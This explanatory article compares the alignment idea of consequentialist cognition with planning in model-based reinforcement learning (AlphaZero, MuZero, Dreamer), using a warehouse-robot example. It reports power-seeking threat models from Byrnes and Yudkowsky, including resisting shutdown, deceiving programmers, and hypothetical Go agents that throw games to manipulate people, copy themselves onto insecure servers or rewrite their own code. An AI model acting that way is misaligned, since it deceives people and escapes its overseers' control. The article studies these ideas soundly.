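# Consequentialist cognition in AI alignment and planning in model-based reinforcement learning

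## Two vocabularies for choosing by consequences

Consequentialist cognition is a term from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. A system has consequentialist cognition when it picks an action because it predicts the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. The word "consequentialist" comes from ethics, where it refers to a family of theories about right and wrong, but alignment writers use it without making a moral claim. A burglar who watches a house to learn when the owners go out is reasoning as a consequentialist in their sense.

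Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, build something that looks much like consequentialist cognition but describe it in different terms. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Model-based agents, such as MuZero and Dreamer, also have a component that predicts the consequences of their actions, and they use those predictions to plan. The question is whether the two descriptions apply to the same systems.

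Arguments about dangerous AI often start from consequentialist agents. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, makes such an argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He reasons that an AI could not run companies for years or found new sciences by acting randomly, so something has to explain how it finds actions that work. The explanation could be imitation of skilled people or consequentialism, by which he means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. He calls consequentialism the main thing that reinforcement-learning agents and model-based planning algorithms provide, and he expects it to produce ruthlessness by default because people design those algorithms to maximize an objective by any means available. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* (2026) similarly predicts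 that reinforcement learning on long tasks will turn AI systems, including language models, into consequentialists and so give them a motive to seek power.

Readers disagree about how strong a claim alignment writers are making. In *Foom and doom 2*, Byrnes says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, expects superintelligences to behave like pure consequentialists unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. A commenter objected that this summary loses an important subtlety in Yudkowsky's words. A reader from machine learning has the more basic difficulty of working out whether such claims cover a chess engine, every agent that learns from reward, or only agents with a learned model.

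### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky explains the term in *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital's wiki of alignment concepts. A consequentialist does X because it predicts that X will lead to Y, and it prefers Y. His example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. People who infer that it would improve its own intelligence if it could are assuming that it can forecast the results of improving itself and of not doing so, and that it expects more paperclips if it does. They are also assuming that it ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips and outputs the immediate action it predicts will lead to more of them.

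By this definition, a system forecasts the outcome of each option, has a preference over outcomes, and outputs the action with the best forecast. What the forecasts turn out to be depends on the particular case, so it isn't part of the definition. The inference about self-improvement needs all three parts. If a machine forecasts well and ranks the outcomes but chooses its actions by some other rule, its forecasts and rankings give no reason to expect that it will improve itself.

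A warehouse robot stands between two shelves, with a small parcel one step to its left and a large parcel two steps to its right. If the robot forecasts that going left will get it the small parcel and going right the large one, prefers large parcels, and goes right for that reason, it is a consequentialist about parcels. Ranking the parcels is enough because the forecasts are certain. If the large parcel were there only on some days, the robot would need to know how much better it is than the small one to decide whether to gamble on it. Yudkowsky makes the same point in a technical aside, saying that a coherent agent with uncertain forecasts needs a utility function, which puts numbers on outcomes, and not only an ordering.

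The definition doesn't specify how the system finds its action. It can use backward chaining, where it starts from the outcome (parcel in the gripper), works out what would bring that about, and repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches something it can do now. A program that works forwards from the present and compares where each option leads also meets the definition.

Many existing programs pass this test over a narrow domain. Yudkowsky's example is a chess program that searches far ahead and chooses moves based on the expected result of those moves and the opponent's replies. The program predicts only what happens on the board, whereas a person can see that a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which wins prize money, which pays for a rental car, which gets to a supermarket that sells milk. Yudkowsky calls this human ability cross-domain consequentialism, and he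 thinks that an AI able to learn many domains and reason across them would start to be a consequentialist about the real world. He traces worrying strategies, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving the programmers, to some degree of consequentialism combined with some grasp of the relevant domains, so a chess program can be consequentialist without being dangerous.

Other systems, which Yudkowsky calls pseudoconsequentialist, behave as if they chose by outcomes but have no explicit model or forecast. His main example is natural selection. Spiders can fairly be said to weave webs because webs catch prey, but webs persisted because earlier spiders that wove them left offspring, not because any mind foresaw the prey. The difference shows when the environment changes. Natural selection did not react at once when humans took up birth control, since the genes of living people reflect what led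 to reproduction in the ancestral past. Similarly, a rat running a maze it has already learned repeats the turns that led to food last time. A reinforcement-learning program that plays Pong may be another example. Yudkowsky writes that it might have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle and might just be re-executing policies that won before. In a sense, it still makes its moves because they will win, but this holds only as long as the game does not change.

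Yudkowsky does not consider this second category safe. Arguments that very different goals lead to the same intermediate strategies require only "at least pseudoconsequentialism". A pseudoconsequentialist process can also produce true consequentialists. Natural selection optimized so hard for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who do forecast and choose. Yudkowsky worries that hard optimization inside a machine might also produce consequentialists.

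Yudkowsky also uses the idea to describe a system's behaviour without examining its internal workings. Someone who faces a far stronger chess player can be more confident that it will win than that it will make any particular move. According to the Arbital entry, as an engine improves past human level, descriptions such as "it tries to control the centre" stop taking precedence over "it makes the moves that win". One reader of the entry was not convinced, and imagined two superhuman engines that an expert could easily tell apart, one with the attacking style of Mikhail Tal and one with the defensive style of Tigran Petrosian. Yudkowsky's claim still holds if style only decides between moves that win equally well. But describing systems this way is less useful for sorting them into kinds, because a player that makes no internal forecasts could fit the description too.

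### The terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers start from the parts of the agent. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the robot's position, and an *action* is something the agent can do there. After each step the environment gives the agent a *reward*, a number the designers chose. In this example, the small parcel gives a reward of 2, the large parcel gives 3, and every other step gives 0. The run ends when the robot reaches either shelf.

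The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, going left gives a return of 2 and going right gives 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so right is better. With a discount of 0.5, going right gives only 1.5, so left is better. If the outcome is uncertain, the agent maximizes the expected return. Suppose the large parcel is there 70 percent of the time. At a discount of 0.9, going right then has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.7 × 3 = 1.89, so left is better. Expected return plays the role that Yudkowsky gives to a utility function.

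A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, such as "from the start, go right". A *value function* estimates the return to expect from a state under a given policy. The starting position has a value of 2.7 if the policy is to go right and 2 if it is to go left. Researchers also assign values to single actions, so an agent can choose by looking up the action with the highest value. A *model* predicts what an action will lead to. For example, it predicts that a step to the right from the start brings the robot to the halfway point with a reward of 0.

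University lecturers sometimes use everyday words for these components. The McGill University slides *Model-Based RL*, which draw on Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, cover how we decide what to do. They pair the value function with emotion and intuition, the model with thinking, and the policy with reflexes and habits.

A *model-free* agent learns without a component built to predict the environment. The robot might store a number each for going left, going right and the halfway point. After every step, it would move the relevant number halfway towards the sum of the reward it just received and 0.9 times the number stored for the next position. After enough trips, the numbers settle near 2, 2.7 and 3, and the robot goes right every time without ever having predicted a parcel.

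A *model-based* agent has the predictive component and plans with it, either when it must act or beforehand. In *decision-time planning*, the robot at the start runs both options through its model, compares 2 with 2.7 and steps right, then plans again at the next state. In *background planning*, the agent makes simulated trips through the model during training and uses the results to improve its policy or its stored values. Later it acts from those without running the model. Designers who need fast reactions tend to favour background planning, while a chess program with minutes for each move has time to search.

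All these robots behave alike until something changes. Suppose someone permanently empties the right-hand shelf. The model-free robot goes right and finds nothing. Its number for the halfway point drops from 3 to 1.5, but its number for going right, which it updated before it reached the shelf, is still 2.7, so it goes right again. The second wasted trip lowers that number to about 2.03, which still beats 2. The third lowers it to 1.35, and the robot then turns left. A decision-time planner whose model keeps the latest observation makes one wasted trip, then compares 2 with 0 and goes left. A background planner with the same corrected model keeps going right until it plans again. The model-free robot's lag is the one Yudkowsky describes in natural selection, on a much shorter timescale.

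### Where the two lists meet

| Yudkowsky's definition | Nearest reinforcement-learning term | The warehouse robot | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast for each option | Model | Right leads to the large parcel, left to the small one | A model may predict rewards or an internal code and no recognizable outcome |
| A preference over outcomes | Reward, discount and value function | 3 for large, 2 for small, discount 0.9 | Designers choose the reward; the value function mixes preference with forecast |
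| Output of the action with the best forecast | Decision-time planner | 2.7 beats 2, so go right | A background planner compares options during training and acts later from a policy |

The value function is the hardest entry to place, because it belongs in the first row as much as in the second. The 2.7 stored for going right depends both on what the robot will find at the end of the walk and on how much a large parcel is worth, and the two can't be separated from the number alone. A model-free agent therefore has something like a forecast, though not one that explicitly represents parcels. Whether the agent counts as a consequentialist depends on whether such a number is enough of a forecast. Yudkowsky requires an explicit model and explicit forecasts, which suggests that it is not, and his treatment of the Pong player suggests the same.

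The terms in the second row also differ. The paperclip maximizer's preference is internal, and the maximizer uses it to rank forecasts. Reward comes to an agent from its environment during training, and the trained agent may rank outcomes by something else. Alignment writers who say that an agent "wants" reward are therefore making a claim that the textbook terms do not imply.

The table has no row for cross-domain reach because reinforcement learning has no matching term. Its researchers speak of the environment, and whoever sets up the task decides what that includes. In the warehouse example, the environment ends at the shelves, so even a planner that is perfect within it makes no forecasts about anything beyond it.

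### Separate words, and a dispute about one of them

In online discussions, some machine-learning readers object that alignment writers invented terms for things that already had names, so that a newcomer has to search to find that "consequentialist agent" mostly means a model-based agent. They make a similar complaint about "inner alignment", the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goals its trainers intended. They see this as mostly a matter of generalization error, the errors a system makes on cases outside its training data. Alignment writers reply that the terms overlap but aren't synonyms, and that a field needs separate words for different ideas. They consider "consequentialist" close to plain English and think the useful question is how far a given algorithm fits the description. Both sides have a point, since the terms in the table do overlap, but swapping one for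 the other would lose some meaning in every row.

Researchers disagree about what counts as reinforcement learning. They use the name for a kind of problem, for the methods that solve it and for the whole discipline. Some hold that it is only a way to state a task, one so general that it covers almost any program with a goal. On this view, model-based methods either fall outside reinforcement learning or belong to a category too wide to be informative. Others treat model-based agents as a central case. For them, reinforcement learning means that outputs can be better or worse, that nobody can supply the right output even afterwards, and that the system therefore has to explore. A program that teaches itself chess meets those conditions, unlike one that learns to label photographs from labelled examples. Still others think the label matters little for safety and would rather ask how much room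 the training leaves for solutions its designers did not foresee.

The boundary affects how to read the arguments about danger. Byrnes lists reinforcement-learning agents and model-based planning algorithms as two sources of consequentialism, and the AI he worries about would combine them. A system can have one without the other. A route planner that searches a fixed map plans without learning anything, while the model-free robot in the warehouse learns from reward and never plans.

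## How tree search, MuZero and Dreamer choose actions

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, combines learning with search. Its designers gave it the rules of each game, and it learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Its successor, MuZero, searches in much the same way but uses a learned model in place of the rules. Dreamer is a separate family of agents that also learn a model of their environment. They run the model forward during training, but once trained they choose actions without search.

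### AlphaZero searches over known rules

A program that compares chess moves by their consequences has to examine the positions they lead to, but there are far too many to examine them all. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) examines only some of them, building a tree with the current position at the root, a branch for each move and a node for each position that follows. It extends the tree mostly below the moves that have turned out well so far. University slides by Rhodes (2020), in *CS 181V*, describe the basic loop. The program selects a path down the tree, adds a node at the end of it, plays on from there with a simple policy, and passes the result back up the path. After many rounds, it chooses one of the moves at the root.

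AlphaZero uses a neural network's judgement instead of playing on. Slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) compare this to an expert Go player, who sizes up a position by recognizing patterns. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is a position, p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is the expected result, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. AlphaZero has a single network that outputs both p and v, although people often speak of a policy network and a value network because the first AlphaGo had two.

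Researchers call one trip down the tree and back a *simulation*. AlphaZero ran 800 of them for each move during training, and each has the same four steps:

1. Selection. From the root, the program picks a move at every node by a score. The score is higher for moves that have done well, that the network considers probable and that the program has seldom tried. It continues until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built.
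2. Expansion. It adds the position it has reached as a new node, with a branch for each legal move.
3. Evaluation. The network estimates the value of the new position and the probabilities of the moves from it. If the game is over at that point, the program uses the true result.
4. Backup. The program carries the value back up the path. Every move on the path gets one more visit and a new average value.

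The program picks moves for both players in this way, so in each simulation AlphaZero plays a short game against itself. It uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to tell when a game has ended and to score it. The rules therefore give AlphaZero an exact model that it doesn't have to learn, and it learns only which moves to explore and how good a position is.

Silver and colleagues describe the selection score only in words. The formula is in slides by Gao (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, which cover AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor whose search AlphaZero took over:

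score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, P is the probability the network assigns to the move, and n is the number of visits to it. N is the total number of visits to all the moves at that node, and c is a constant that sets the weight given to exploration.

Suppose a node has two moves, left and right, and c is 1.25. The network gives left a probability of 0.7 and right a probability of 0.3. The program has tried left 10 times, with an average value of 0.2, and right 5 times, with an average value of 0.5.

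Left: 0.2 + 1.25 × 0.7 × √15 / 11 ≈ 0.51

Right: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.3 × √15 / 6 ≈ 0.74

The program explores right, although the network gives left more than twice the probability. The network's probabilities matter most while there are few visits. By now the positions below right have a higher average value than those below left, and the program has explored fewer of them. If this simulation ends in a position worth 0.8, right's average rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and its visit count from 5 to 6.

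The program will still select left again eventually. Each visit to right lowers the exploration term for right and raises the one for left, because it increases the total N. If right's average stayed at 0.5, the program would select right twelve times in a row and then go back to left.

After running its simulations, AlphaZero uses the visit counts at the root to choose which move to play. In training it picks moves with probability proportional to their counts, which keeps its games varied, and in matches it plays the move with the most visits. A move can have a high average value after one overly favorable evaluation, but it gets many visits only if that average stays high in later simulations.

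Traditional chess engines such as Stockfish use minimax, which assumes the best reply at every turn and passes a single value up the tree. AlphaZero instead averages its evaluations of the positions it has searched below a move. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because the errors in its evaluations tend to cancel out, while minimax carries the largest error up to the root. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of the 100 games they played.

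The search also supplies the training data. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game and stores, for each position, the share of visits that each move received (π) and the final result of the game (z). Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the real result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards the choices of the search, so the network gradually learns to propose at first sight what the search took 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from those better proposals.

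### MuZero searches over a learned model

Nobody can hand a program the exact rules of a warehouse, and for a video game the rules are buried in the game's code. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replace the rules with three functions that MuZero learns:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

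The *representation function* h turns the observations so far (in Atari games, the last 32 screen images and the accompanying actions) into a *hidden state*, an array of numbers. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* f has the same role as AlphaZero's network, but takes a hidden state as input instead of a board. The superscripts count steps into the predicted future. The model uses real observations only at step 0, and g computes each later hidden state from the previous one.

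In the warehouse, h would turn the robot's camera image at the start into s⁰. The search tries going right, and g returns a reward of 0 and a new hidden state s¹. If f gives s¹ a value of 3, going right comes out at 2.7 and going left at 2, as they did for the decision-time planner. For a simulation that goes l steps deep, the value that MuZero carries back to the root is

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

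In the warehouse example, the hidden state s¹ need not contain anything that a person could read as "halfway to the large parcel".

The rest of the search is close to AlphaZero's. In the selection score, c now grows slowly with the number of visits. It starts at 1.25 and gains only about 0.001 by the fifteenth visit, so the worked step above gives the same result. Since game scores can be any size, MuZero also rescales the Q values to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the current tree.

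MuZero can check which moves are legal at the root of the tree, but not further down, because it searches without the game's rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on the network to learn to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, so training treats the end as a state that never changes, and the network should keep predicting the same value. The function g is deterministic, so it returns one next state for each action. If the large parcel were there on 70 percent of days, and the camera couldn't show which days, a well-trained g would predict a single reward of about 2.1 rather than represent two possible days.

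Training starts from a stretch of stored play. The program encodes the observations at the start of the stretch with h, then feeds the actions it really took through g, one after another, for five steps. At each step it compares its predictions with three targets:

loss = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ]

The sum runs over k from 0 to 5, and again there is a small penalty on large weights. The first term compares the predicted reward with the reward u that the agent received. The second compares the predicted value with a target z. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari games, it is the next ten rewards plus the search's own estimate of what follows:

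zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

The last term compares the predicted move probabilities with π, the share of visits the search gave each move at that moment. Board games have no rewards before the end, so the reward term drops out for them. The environment supplies only the rewards and final results used in these targets. MuZero's own search supplies the whole policy target and, in Atari, part of the value target, so the model partly learns to predict the agent's own future choices.

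No term in MuZero's loss compares a hidden state with the next observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require the hidden state to hold enough information to redraw the screen, or to match the true state of the game. Their reason is that earlier models that predicted whole images spent most of their capacity on detail that did not affect the score. They write that MuZero can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning." Whether such predictions count as predictions of outcomes depends on the alignment definition.

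MuZero runs a new search each time it has to act, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. While it gathers training data in Atari, it picks actions at random with probabilities that depend on the visit counts and on a *temperature* T:

probability of a ∝ N(a)^(1/T)

If the search visits one action 10 times and another 5 times, a temperature of 1 gives the first action a probability of two thirds. At 0.25, the lowest temperature Schrittwieser and colleagues used, its probability is about 94 percent. They lowered the temperature in stages, so that the agent tried many actions early in training and mostly chose the one its search had visited most towards the end.

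The results show that a learned model can be good enough to search with. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze also searches positions from old games again, using its latest network. These new searches provide the policy target in 80 percent of its training updates. This variant therefore plans in the background as well as at decision time.

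### Dreamer trains inside its model

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2025) introduced DreamerV3, the version of Dreamer that most later work builds on. Its description of the agent is close to Yudkowsky's definition of a consequentialist. A world model predicts the outcomes of possible actions, a network called the *critic* judges how good each outcome is, and another called the *actor* "chooses actions to reach the best outcomes". But in Dreamer these steps happen at different times, and most of them are over before the trained agent acts.

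The world model is a *recurrent state-space model*, which describes the situation at each moment in two parts. One is a running memory h (not to be confused with MuZero's function of the same letter), and the other is a code z for what the agent observes now:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The sign ~ means that the model draws the code at random from a distribution. The first line updates the memory from the last code and the last action. The second produces the current code from the memory and the observation x, such as a camera image. The third predicts the code from the memory alone. Other parts of the model use h and z to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation.

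The model can run without a camera because it has two ways to get the code. During training, it infers the code from observations and also learns to predict that code without seeing the current observation (*DreamTest*, 2026). Later it can use its predictions alone to generate a series of imagined states for any sequence of actions. *DreamTest* uses such a model for another purpose, to find starting conditions in which an already trained agent would fail.

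The main part of the training loss is

−ln p(xₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(rₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(cₜ | zₜ, hₜ)

where c records whether the episode continued. Each term is large if the model gave a low probability to what really happened. Two further terms shrink the gap between the code that the model infers from the observation and the code that it guesses without it. One of them moves the guess towards the code, and the other, with a tenth of the weight, moves the code towards something easier to guess. If that second pull were too strong, the model could make its task trivial by leaving information out of the code. To guard against this, Hafner and colleagues also switch both terms off once the gap is small.

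The reconstruction term, −ln p(xₜ | zₜ, hₜ), has no counterpart in MuZero. It makes the model keep enough information to reconstruct what the agent saw, and it also lets researchers view the model's predictions as images. Given five images of a maze or a walking robot and a list of actions, DreamerV3 can generate the next 45. The drawback, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is that the loss rewards the model for matching its observations even when this doesn't affect any value calculation.

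On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the model's codes, and found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction. That finding is specific to DreamerV3. *MuDreamer* (2024) and *R2-Dreamer* (2026) don't use reconstruction, and *R2-Dreamer* leaves the training of the actor and critic unchanged. A Dreamer agent's forecasts can therefore be pictures that a person can check or codes that nobody can read, and the agent learns to act by the same method in either case.

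The actor and critic learn from *imagined rollouts*. The program takes a state from stored experience, the actor picks an action, and the model predicts the next state and reward. This repeats for about 15 steps without any contact with the real environment. The program then works out a target return for each imagined state, going backwards from the end:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here v is the critic's estimate, which also serves as the return at the final state. λ, set to 0.95 in DreamerV3, controls how much the return relies on imagined rewards rather than the critic's estimate for the next state. The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor learns to take actions that raise them.

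Suppose the warehouse robot imagines going right twice, with a discount of 0.9. The first step has a reward of 0 and the second has a reward of 3. The critic is still learning and values the halfway point at 2 when it should be 3. The target return for the start is 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 3) = 2.655, already close to the true 2.7. If the critic's current estimate for the start is 2.2, going right did better than expected by 0.455, so training makes the actor more likely to go right. An imagined trip to the left returns 2, which is 0.2 below the estimate, so training makes going left less likely. (A small bonus for varied behaviour keeps the actor from settling too early.)

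In this scheme, each rollout follows one action and is judged against the critic's estimate, so the program compares left and right only indirectly, over many rollouts. Earlier versions of Dreamer used a different method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a version that traces the imagined return back through the model to calculate how a slight change in each action would have altered that return.

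The trained agent acts "without lookahead planning", in Hafner and colleagues' words. Part of the world model still runs, because the actor reads the memory and the code, which the agent has to update with each new observation. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026), which builds on DreamerV3, describes acting as a single pass through the encoder, the recurrent core and the actor. The parts of the world model that predict future codes and rewards have no role when the agent chooses an action.

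You can't tell from an agent's world model whether the agent plans when it acts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, classes every version of Dreamer as background planning but notes that Dreamer grew out of an agent called PlaNet, which used model predictive control, a form of decision-time planning. Both agents use the same world model, a recurrent state-space model that Dreamer took over from PlaNet.

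### Dreamer 4 and other successors

Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), applies this method to a much larger model. A network with 400 million parameters compresses video into codes, and another with 1.6 billion predicts how the codes change. Training has three phases. The model first learns to predict video, mainly from 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. It then gains a reward predictor and a policy, which starts by imitating the recorded players. In the last phase, reinforcement learning improves the policy on imagined rollouts. The large network stays fixed during this phase, and only the small parts that output actions and values change.

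The policy update is cruder than DreamerV3's because it uses only whether an imagined action did better or worse than the value estimate, not by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose this so that tasks with large rewards wouldn't outweigh the others. They also penalize the policy for moving far from the imitation policy, which keeps its behaviour reasonable.

Dreamer 4 has two safeguards against wishful forecasts, which in Yudkowsky's terms keep the forecast separate from the preference. The network receives a description of the current task, but the part that predicts the video can't access it, so the task can affect the forecast only through the policy's actions. The policy trains partly on recordings picked for their successes, but the prediction part trains only on evenly sampled recordings, because a model trained mostly on successes would predict too many of them.

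To test the forecasts, Hafner and colleagues let a person play inside the model with a mouse and keyboard. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

A policy trained in this imperfect copy still worked in the real game. Dreamer 4 never acted in Minecraft during training, yet it found a diamond in 0.7 percent of 1,000 hour-long episodes. Finding one takes experienced people about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed, in 29 percent of episodes, compared with 11 percent for a policy built on Google's Gemma 3 model that only imitated the same recordings. During the test, a fixed series of prompts specified which item to get next,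 so the researchers, not the agent, planned the order of the steps on the scale of minutes.

In 2026, other researchers published agents that mostly change the world model and keep Dreamer's training on imagined rollouts. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) uses DreamerV3's 15-step rollouts and its actor and critic losses. *DreamFormer* (2026) trains robots to handle objects according to language instructions. Its world model is a transformer that stays fixed while the actor learns, so that training the actor can't alter what the model represents.

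*Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* adds something closer to an explicit comparison of actions. Its agent has to pick both a type of action and a setting for it, as a robot might choose between pushing and turning and then decide how far. During training, the program runs the model one step ahead from every imagined state for each type of action, estimates the value of each result, and uses those values to improve the actor. This is a clear case of a program forecasting each option and ranking the forecasts, but the program doesn't do it once the agent is in use.

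### How far ahead they look

These programs all look ahead a limited number of steps and use a learned value estimate for what comes after, except when an AlphaZero simulation reaches the end of a game. In a tree search, the number of steps varies because promising moves are searched more deeply. MuZero trains its model on five-step sequences, but its search can apply the dynamics function as many times as needed.

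Dreamer relies on its critic's value estimate for everything beyond the first 15 imagined steps. In Minecraft, where agents act 20 times a second, those steps cover three quarters of a second. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, the first 15 steps of a constant stream of rewards would contain only about 4 percent of its total value, so the critic has to estimate the other 96 percent. *DiffDreamer* (2026), which trains an agent to fly a quadrotor drone, explains that mixing value estimates into the return avoids the bias that would come from cutting it off at the last imagined step.

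At that discount, even the critic gives a diamond five minutes away less than a ten-millionth of the weight of one within reach. DreamerV3 also receives a reward for each of eleven earlier items, from the first log to the iron pickaxe, and these rewards are presumably the main reason it reaches the diamond. Its imagined rollouts predict the effects of the next few movements, and nearly everything later influences the actor only through a single number, the critic's estimate of future reward.

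| | AlphaZero | MuZero | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | The next position and the result of a finished game, exactly, from the rules | Reward, value and the search's own choices, through a hidden state | A code for the next observation, the reward and whether the episode continues |
| When the program consults it | Before every move, in training and in play | Before every decision, in training and in use | In training; the finished agent uses it only to keep track of the present |
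| How far ahead it looks | As deep as the search goes, sometimes to the end of the game | As deep as the search goes, with a model trained on five-step sequences | About 15 imagined steps in DreamerV3 |
| What stands in for the future beyond that | The network's value for the last position | The network's value for the last hidden state | The critic's value for the last imagined state |

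## The view that a planning agent is a consequentialist

Yudkowsky and Byrnes both count planning agents as consequentialists, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky looks at how a program such as AlphaGo picks its moves, while Byrnes starts by asking how any AI could become highly capable. Their reasons don't apply to all the same agents, which matters for Dreamer.

### Yudkowsky on Minecraft, GPT-2 and AlphaGo

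*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* (2023) records a 2022 chatroom conversation in which the blogger Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky discuss which AI systems are consequentialist and to what degree. Alexander asked Yudkowsky to imagine an AI that learns Minecraft from rewards for accomplishments such as finding diamonds or slaying dragons. The AI might become a "laser-like consequentialist" that pursues whichever accomplishment is next on the list, or it might come to value things that usually help, such as food and good tools, for their own sake.

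Alexander thinks of people as bundles of drives of that sort, and Yudkowsky had already given an evolutionary explanation for why they would be. Our ancestors didn't know what would leave them more descendants. A mutation that makes an animal dislike rotten food is also much more likely to arise than one that makes it want descendants and understand how eating rotten food affects how many it will have.

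Yudkowsky had never played Minecraft, so he guessed what kind of agent DeepMind would build for it. In his guess, a value network learns from rewards for the game's usual achievements. Each achievement earns a reward only once, so the agent learns to do many things. A policy network suggests actions, and a Monte Carlo tree search compares their results. In the more realistic version, the search uses a learned network that predicts what happens in Minecraft, which makes the agent similar to MuZero.

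Yudkowsky expected this agent's plans to match the rewarded achievements quite closely. The value network estimates which achievements the agent can reach from its current state, and how soon. If its estimates are a little too high whenever the agent is carrying a lot of food, and this makes the agent miss achievements during training, further training will correct the error. The same is true of optimistic mistakes in the predictor, which the search might otherwise select for. Some flaws would probably survive, such as blind spots in the policy network and the value network's errors in odd situations, but a human observer would see only clever play. He made this prediction only for an agent that stays in the environment it trained in. He thought the same training might work for a generally intelligent player, provided that the reward covered everything the designers wanted and the player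 stayed at human level. In his view, no known task that could save the world from other AIs meets those conditions.

Alexander asked whether even fairly weak AIs are closer to the laser than to people. Yudkowsky answered that AlphaGo and similar systems are "more consequentialist than humans are most of the time" because tree search is such a large and intrinsic part of them.

DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4, the agents that later found diamonds in Minecraft, don't fit his sketch. They have a learned predictor and a value estimate but no tree search, so his reason for calling AlphaGo consequentialist doesn't apply to them. His point about training does apply, since training would also remove a Dreamer agent's fondness for food if it hurt performance. But training would do the same to a model-free agent, which may be only pseudoconsequentialist by his definition. Training pressure therefore explains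 why an agent acts as if it wants diamonds, but doesn't show that the agent forecasts outcomes and compares them.

Yudkowsky put GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, far below people. This puzzled Alexander, because GPT-2 seems to have the goal of imitating text and achieves it very consistently. Yudkowsky replied that doing something reliably isn't enough, and gave a blender as an example. He said a consequentialist checks possible paths through events and reaches the same kind of outcome from different starting points. He thought GPT-2 very probably doesn't do that, though he admitted that nobody knows what goes on inside it. He did call the training process that produced GPT-2 "sort of consequentialist".

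Alexander then asked what AlphaGo lacks, given that it searches. Yudkowsky described three systems that would be more consequentialist about Go:

- One loses some games on purpose because it has learned that people who think they have a chance are more likely to play again, and it wants to win as many games as possible.
- One exploits a network flaw to copy itself onto poorly defended servers, where it can play and win more games.
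- One rewrites parts of its own code and tests whether the new version wins more.

For the first two, he specified that nobody had trained the system to do this. AlphaGo does none of these things because it forecasts only to the end of the game. He also imagined a computer fast enough to match AlphaGo by brute-force search alone, and said it would be "more purely consequentialist" over the same narrow domain.

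These comparisons make consequentialism a matter of degree, depending on how much of the choice comes from search and how much of the world the search covers. The brute-force player relies more on search than AlphaGo does, but its search covers the same amount of the world. An AlphaZero that played its network's first suggestion without searching would be less consequentialist than the full program, even when both chose the same move. Yudkowsky considers AlphaGo a consequentialist over a very small domain.

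### Byrnes's argument from capability to ruthlessness

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes writes about a future AI that he predicts will use the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain, which he regards as a form of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. Like Dreamer, this AI has a critic and a learned model, but it also uses the critic to judge plans while it acts, and it never stops learning. He expects its safety profile to be more like MuZero's than a language model's, though not exactly like either.

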